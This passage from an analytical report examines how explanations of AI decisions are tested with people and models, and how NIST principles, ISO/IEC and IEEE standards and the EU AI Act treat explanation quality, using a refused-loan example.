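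In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the main task, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names and used hard-to-distinguish bird species for much of the study, so participants had to rely on the explanations. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Fong, one of HIVE's designers, puts the figure at around 25% for pictures the model got wrong, so the explanations didn't help in the cases where users most need help.

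One of the four methods was GradCAM, which had done almost as well as FastSHAP when researchers removed the top-ranked squares. A good deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that people can use a heatmap to spot errors. Participants still liked having explanations and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

HIVE has its own weaknesses. Kim and colleagues had to simplify some explanations because the originals overwhelmed people in trial runs. For example, one method sorts a picture through a tree with 511 decision points, but participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE relies on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions differ widely. It also objects that HIVE hides the strength of each match, which the classifier uses. A poor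 result could therefore reflect how HIVE presented an explanation as well as the method that produced it.

### How often researchers test with people

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned some form of testing or feedback from people. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation with people.

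The true share is probably higher. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview". The published list does not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". It would also miss papers that describe their participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be just 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which had tested with users. The exact figure is uncertain, but on either count most papers present explanations that nobody outside the research team has tried to use.

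Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants only whether they found the output explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Few would meet the standard of the loan experiment, which compared people's decisions with and without an explanation.

Part of the reason is that an automatic score takes a few lines of code, while a study with human participants takes more work and money. Fong lists the programming skills needed to build a study, payments to participants, and the time for trial runs, ethics approval and quality control.

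### Multimodal models in place of participants

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026), Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tried to reduce this cost by replacing participants with multimodal models, which accept both text and pictures. They adapted five published studies and gave the tasks to 14 models. They expected the models to rank the explanations from best to worst in the same order as people did, but not to match people's scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

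| Study | What the models judged or used | Average correlation | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | 6 kinds of recommendation | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Learning a rule from examples | 3 kinds of teaching | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Predicting someone's income | 3 kinds of help | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Improving a medical model | 3 kinds of dashboard | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
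| Acting on a loan rejection | 200 plans for getting accepted | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst at 0.31.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Three of the studies compare only three conditions, and half of the six possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human result, so a model that guessed would often seem to agree. The figure for loan rejections shows that the models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, but it doesn't compare the models with individual people's ratings. In the income study, the comparison condition had no AI advice, so the result mixes the effect of an explanation with the effect of the advice.

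In the medical task, the models had to choose which data to train on, using dashboards that showed statistics about the data, an account of the model, or both. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the more capable models in the test, ranked the dashboards almost in reverse. Kenny and colleagues also had a language model check 420 responses. In that check, 21% of the responses contradicted the numbers in the prompt and 16% misused the results of earlier attempts. In another task, guessing people's professions from short biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations could add little, so the researchers moved it to an appendix.

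Agreement was higher when the original study had found large differences between explanations. This limits the method's usefulness, because the differences that matter are often small. A stand-in would have to detect effects as small as the average benefit that Haag's meta-analysis found from adding explanations.

Asking one model the same question 100 times does not reproduce the variety of 100 people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped models far more than people, so a model might rank two explanations correctly but greatly overstate how much either would help a person. Kenny and colleagues recommend their method to supplement tests with people, for example by choosing which explanations to test. That seems reasonable when the candidates are very different.

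### Speed and conversation

Neither MIB nor HIVE scores latency. Speed affects MIB results only because the slowest methods could not finish on the larger models and so have no score there. HIVE participants see finished explanations, so a method that takes a minute per picture is at no disadvantage to one that takes milliseconds. Some researchers report times separately. For Llama-3.1-8B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 14 to 16 minutes to train JuntaLearner on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes to test every attention head individually. But this training produces a circuit for a whole type of task, while an operator wants to know about one answer.

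Benchmarks could easily include speed. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* already compares formal methods under fixed time limits, although its shortest limit is 100 seconds. The same design with limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds would show which methods are still faithful when a person is waiting.

Whole conversations are harder to score. The 343-turn test by Barbu and colleagues checks whether a system calls the right function at each turn, but not whether the explanation is faithful or what the user concludes from it. A fixed script of questions also cannot show what happens when a misleading answer leads the user to ask the wrong next question. A benchmark could instead give users a fixed goal, let them ask whatever they like and then test what they learned. The Explanation Navigator study came close by testing participants after the chat, but it tested only whether they could read an explanation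 correctly, so a system that explained its model unfaithfully could still have scored well.

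## Official standards and legal duties to explain

Benchmark designers disagree about which scores to trust. A standards body or a legislature could settle this by choosing one test and a minimum result, but the main official texts in the United States and Europe mostly define terms, list methods or create duties. A reviewer judging whether a particular explanation is good enough usually still has to choose the test and decide what counts as passing.

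### NIST's four principles

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement institute. Its researchers Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four properties for any system that is meant to explain itself:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or for the way it works.
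- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output. In other words, it is faithful.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The colonoscopy device follows the principle of knowledge limits when it displays "no-prediction" for an unclear polyp.

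Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A bank's model can be right to reject an applicant even if the explanation given for the rejection is wrong. They note that researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanations. They review many ways to test explanations, such as deleting the pixels an explanation ranks highest or asking people to predict a model's output, but do not choose among them. They found little work on testing whether a system recognizes its own limits. The document defines terms and lists methods but sets no minimum standard that an explanation must meet.

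NIST's 2021 report "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" covers follow-up questions by distinguishing three kinds of interaction. In a "declarative" explanation, the system gives its reasons and the exchange ends. In a one-way interaction, the user can submit different queries. In a two-way interaction, the system can also ask the user questions. The researchers knew of no system that did this in 2021, but the Explainability Assistant now asks for a missing detail in some cases. None of the four principles requires a particular degree of interaction, and the researchers note that companies may have a reason to limit it, since many explanations of the same system could together expose trade secrets.

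The principles include no time limit either, though the researchers recognize that urgency affects what an explanation should contain. They consider it appropriate that a tornado warning gives almost no reasons, because people have to understand it and act quickly.

### ISO/IEC, IEEE and European standards

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, TS 6254, titled *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. According to its introduction, it offers a taxonomy and a list of approaches that organizations can use to comply with regulations. It has a clause on evaluating explanations, another on interactive tools, and an annex on problems such as excessive persuasion and information overload. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance, but this does not include setting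 a pass mark for explanations or a time limit for producing them.

In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC define an explanation as a rationale or a justification, expressed so that people can understand it. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification only has to give sufficient reasons for choosing that decision, whether or not those reasons played any part in it. An organization can therefore meet this definition with an explanation that is not faithful to how the system reached its decision.

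The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. Measuring this is close to testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model. Behavioural accuracy differs from faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues cite research showing that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead people about how the model works.

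IEEE, a professional body for engineers, comes closer to a test in its standard 7001-2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard defines levels from 0 to 5 for each kind of audience. At level 3, users can ask for a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. These levels address speed and follow-up questions, but a reviewer checks only whether the system has the function, so a system that gives instant but unfaithful answers could still reach a high level. The standard also does not define "immediate" in seconds. IEEE's separate guide to explainable AI, 2894-2024, sets no requirements.

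European standards will carry more legal weight. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards for the EU's AI Act are late. In mid-2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported that work on them was continuing. They include a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which could eventually make the duties described below more precise.

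### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys a credit model from a software company is a deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, while Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the accuracy of the system's decisions and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. The Act does not require a figure for the accuracy of the explanations.

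Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system in use be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fit an operator's needs well, but the Act does not limit how often operators may follow wrong advice, and the loan experiment suggests that explanations can lead them to follow it more often.

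Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, separately entitles people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article contains no test for "clear and meaningful", no deadline and no right to a second answer.

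The bank's model is still high-risk when a loan officer is involved. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines classify Annex III systems by their intended purpose alone. By contrast, the colonoscopy device falls under medical device rules, so even if it counts as high-risk, Article 86 gives the patient no right to an explanation of its label. Automated cars fall mainly under separate vehicle laws.

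### When the duties begin

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, largely because the standards were late. Parliament and the Council adopted the changes in June 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* recounts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk duties, including Articles 13, 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I.

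The start date of the right to an explanation is harder to determine. Under Article 113, *Entry into Force and Application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for certain listed parts, which do not include the chapter containing Article 86. An applicant could argue that the right already exists, because the legislature postponed other provisions but not this one.

A bank could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying its model as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It could also point out that the Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private bank that kept its old model might never owe an explanation under Article 86.

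The applicant may also be able to use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. The research programme AlgoSoc has published an argument that Article 86 may add little in practice because this older right overshadows it. But Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a model's output, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often do not. The GDPR does set a deadline, normally one month, for an organization to answer a request. An applicant can wait that long for a first answer, but a month between replies would be too long for a useful conversation.

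### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model estimates that an average applicant has a 72% chance of repaying a loan and that one applicant has a 50% chance. The bank requires 60%, so it refuses the loan. In its letter, the bank lists three feature scores: −15 percentage points for credit history, −5 for income and −2 for the size of the loan. The scores add up to the 22-point difference between the two estimates, and the bank writes that credit history counted most.

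A reviewer could use each text to check different things:

| Text | What the reviewer could check | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's principles | Whether applicants understand the letter, and whether the scores reflect how the model works | How many applicants must understand it, and how close the scores must be |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Whether the letter gives causes of the decision or only a sufficient reason for it | Which of the two the applicant should get |
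| IEEE 7001 | Whether the applicant can ask why the model refused and what it would do in another case | Whether the answers are faithful |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Whether the bank has proper instructions and a trained officer who can overrule the model | Whether the scores help the officer notice a wrong refusal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Whether the letter covers the model's role and the main elements of the decision | When an explanation is clear and meaningful enough |

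The letter is incomplete under Article 86 because its feature scores describe what influenced the model but don't show whether the model made the decision or only advised an officer, who may have had other reasons. The reviewer doesn't need to run any test before asking the bank to add an explanation of the model's role.

Checking the scores takes more work, because the reviewer has to replace the applicant's credit history with an average one and run the model again. The estimate rises from 50% to 56%, which is still too low for a loan, so an applicant who reads the letter and spends a year repairing their credit history would be refused again if nothing else changed. The score of −15 can still be a correct Shapley value, since Shapley values are averages.

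Whether the letter fails is a matter of judgment. The bank could defend the scores under NIST's principle of explanation accuracy by arguing that they describe the model correctly. The reviewer could object under the meaningful principle that applicants will draw the wrong conclusion from them. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the bank should probably disclose the 60% requirement and what would have changed the result, but Article 86 does not explicitly require either.

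A justification in the ISO/IEC sense could be even less useful. Suppose the bank's policy allows it to refuse anyone who has missed two payments, as this applicant has. The missed payments are sufficient grounds for refusal even if the model's low estimate depended mainly on the applicant's postcode. If people with missed payments also tend to live in postcodes that the model scores badly, the missed-payments rule might reproduce most of the model's decisions and get a high score for behavioural accuracy. The reviewer would have to rerun the model with a different postcode to discover its effect.

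### Should there be a pass mark?

Fixed thresholds would make explanations easier to compare. Without them, a bank can report whichever test favours its method, and a reviewer who considers the result too low has no agreed figure to cite. Two suppliers can both call their explanations accurate even though they measured different things. A common test would let the bank choose between them and show whether an update had made explanations worse. Phillips and colleagues consider structured measurement essential for progress in the field, though they do not propose a threshold.

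The main objection to a legal threshold is that it requires a good metric. A law based on deletion scores, for example, could favour different methods from a law based on insertion scores. If the EU wrote a poor metric into a harmonised standard, companies that met the standard would be presumed to comply with the law and would have little reason to adopt a better test until the standard changed.

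Explanations can also meet a required standard while often failing in the cases that matter most. Suppose a rule requires explanations to predict the model's decision correctly in 90% of cases. A bank's explanations succeed for 95% of 900 clear applications but only 50% of 100 close ones, which is no better than a coin toss. The bank passes with 905 successes in 1,000, even though its explanations are unreliable for applicants who narrowly miss a loan, who have the most use for them.

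Companies may also optimize for the test. Phillips and colleagues describe attacks on methods such as LIME, in which a developer builds a system that recognizes the altered records these methods use and treats them differently from real applications. The explanations then make an unfair model look fair. A faithfulness test that uses the same kind of altered records could give this system an excellent score.

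Human performance is also an unsafe minimum standard for explanations. Phillips and colleagues conclude from psychological research that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. They also cite evidence that most types of explanation that forensic scientists give juries are misleading or easily confused. A rule that a model must explain itself as well as a loan officer does could therefore be very easy to meet.

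These objections apply less to response time, because people can agree on how to measure it. Some tasks also have a natural time limit, so a standard could reasonably require that a driver or doctor receive an explanation in time to act on it. For faithfulness, a more defensible rule for now would specify what organizations must report instead of the score they must reach. The bank would have to disclose which test it used, how it removed features, and its separate results for clear and close applications. Reviewers could then compare banks that used the same test, and the rule could stay in place if the metric changed. But a bank could publish poor results and carry on as before unless the regulator also had the power to reject them.
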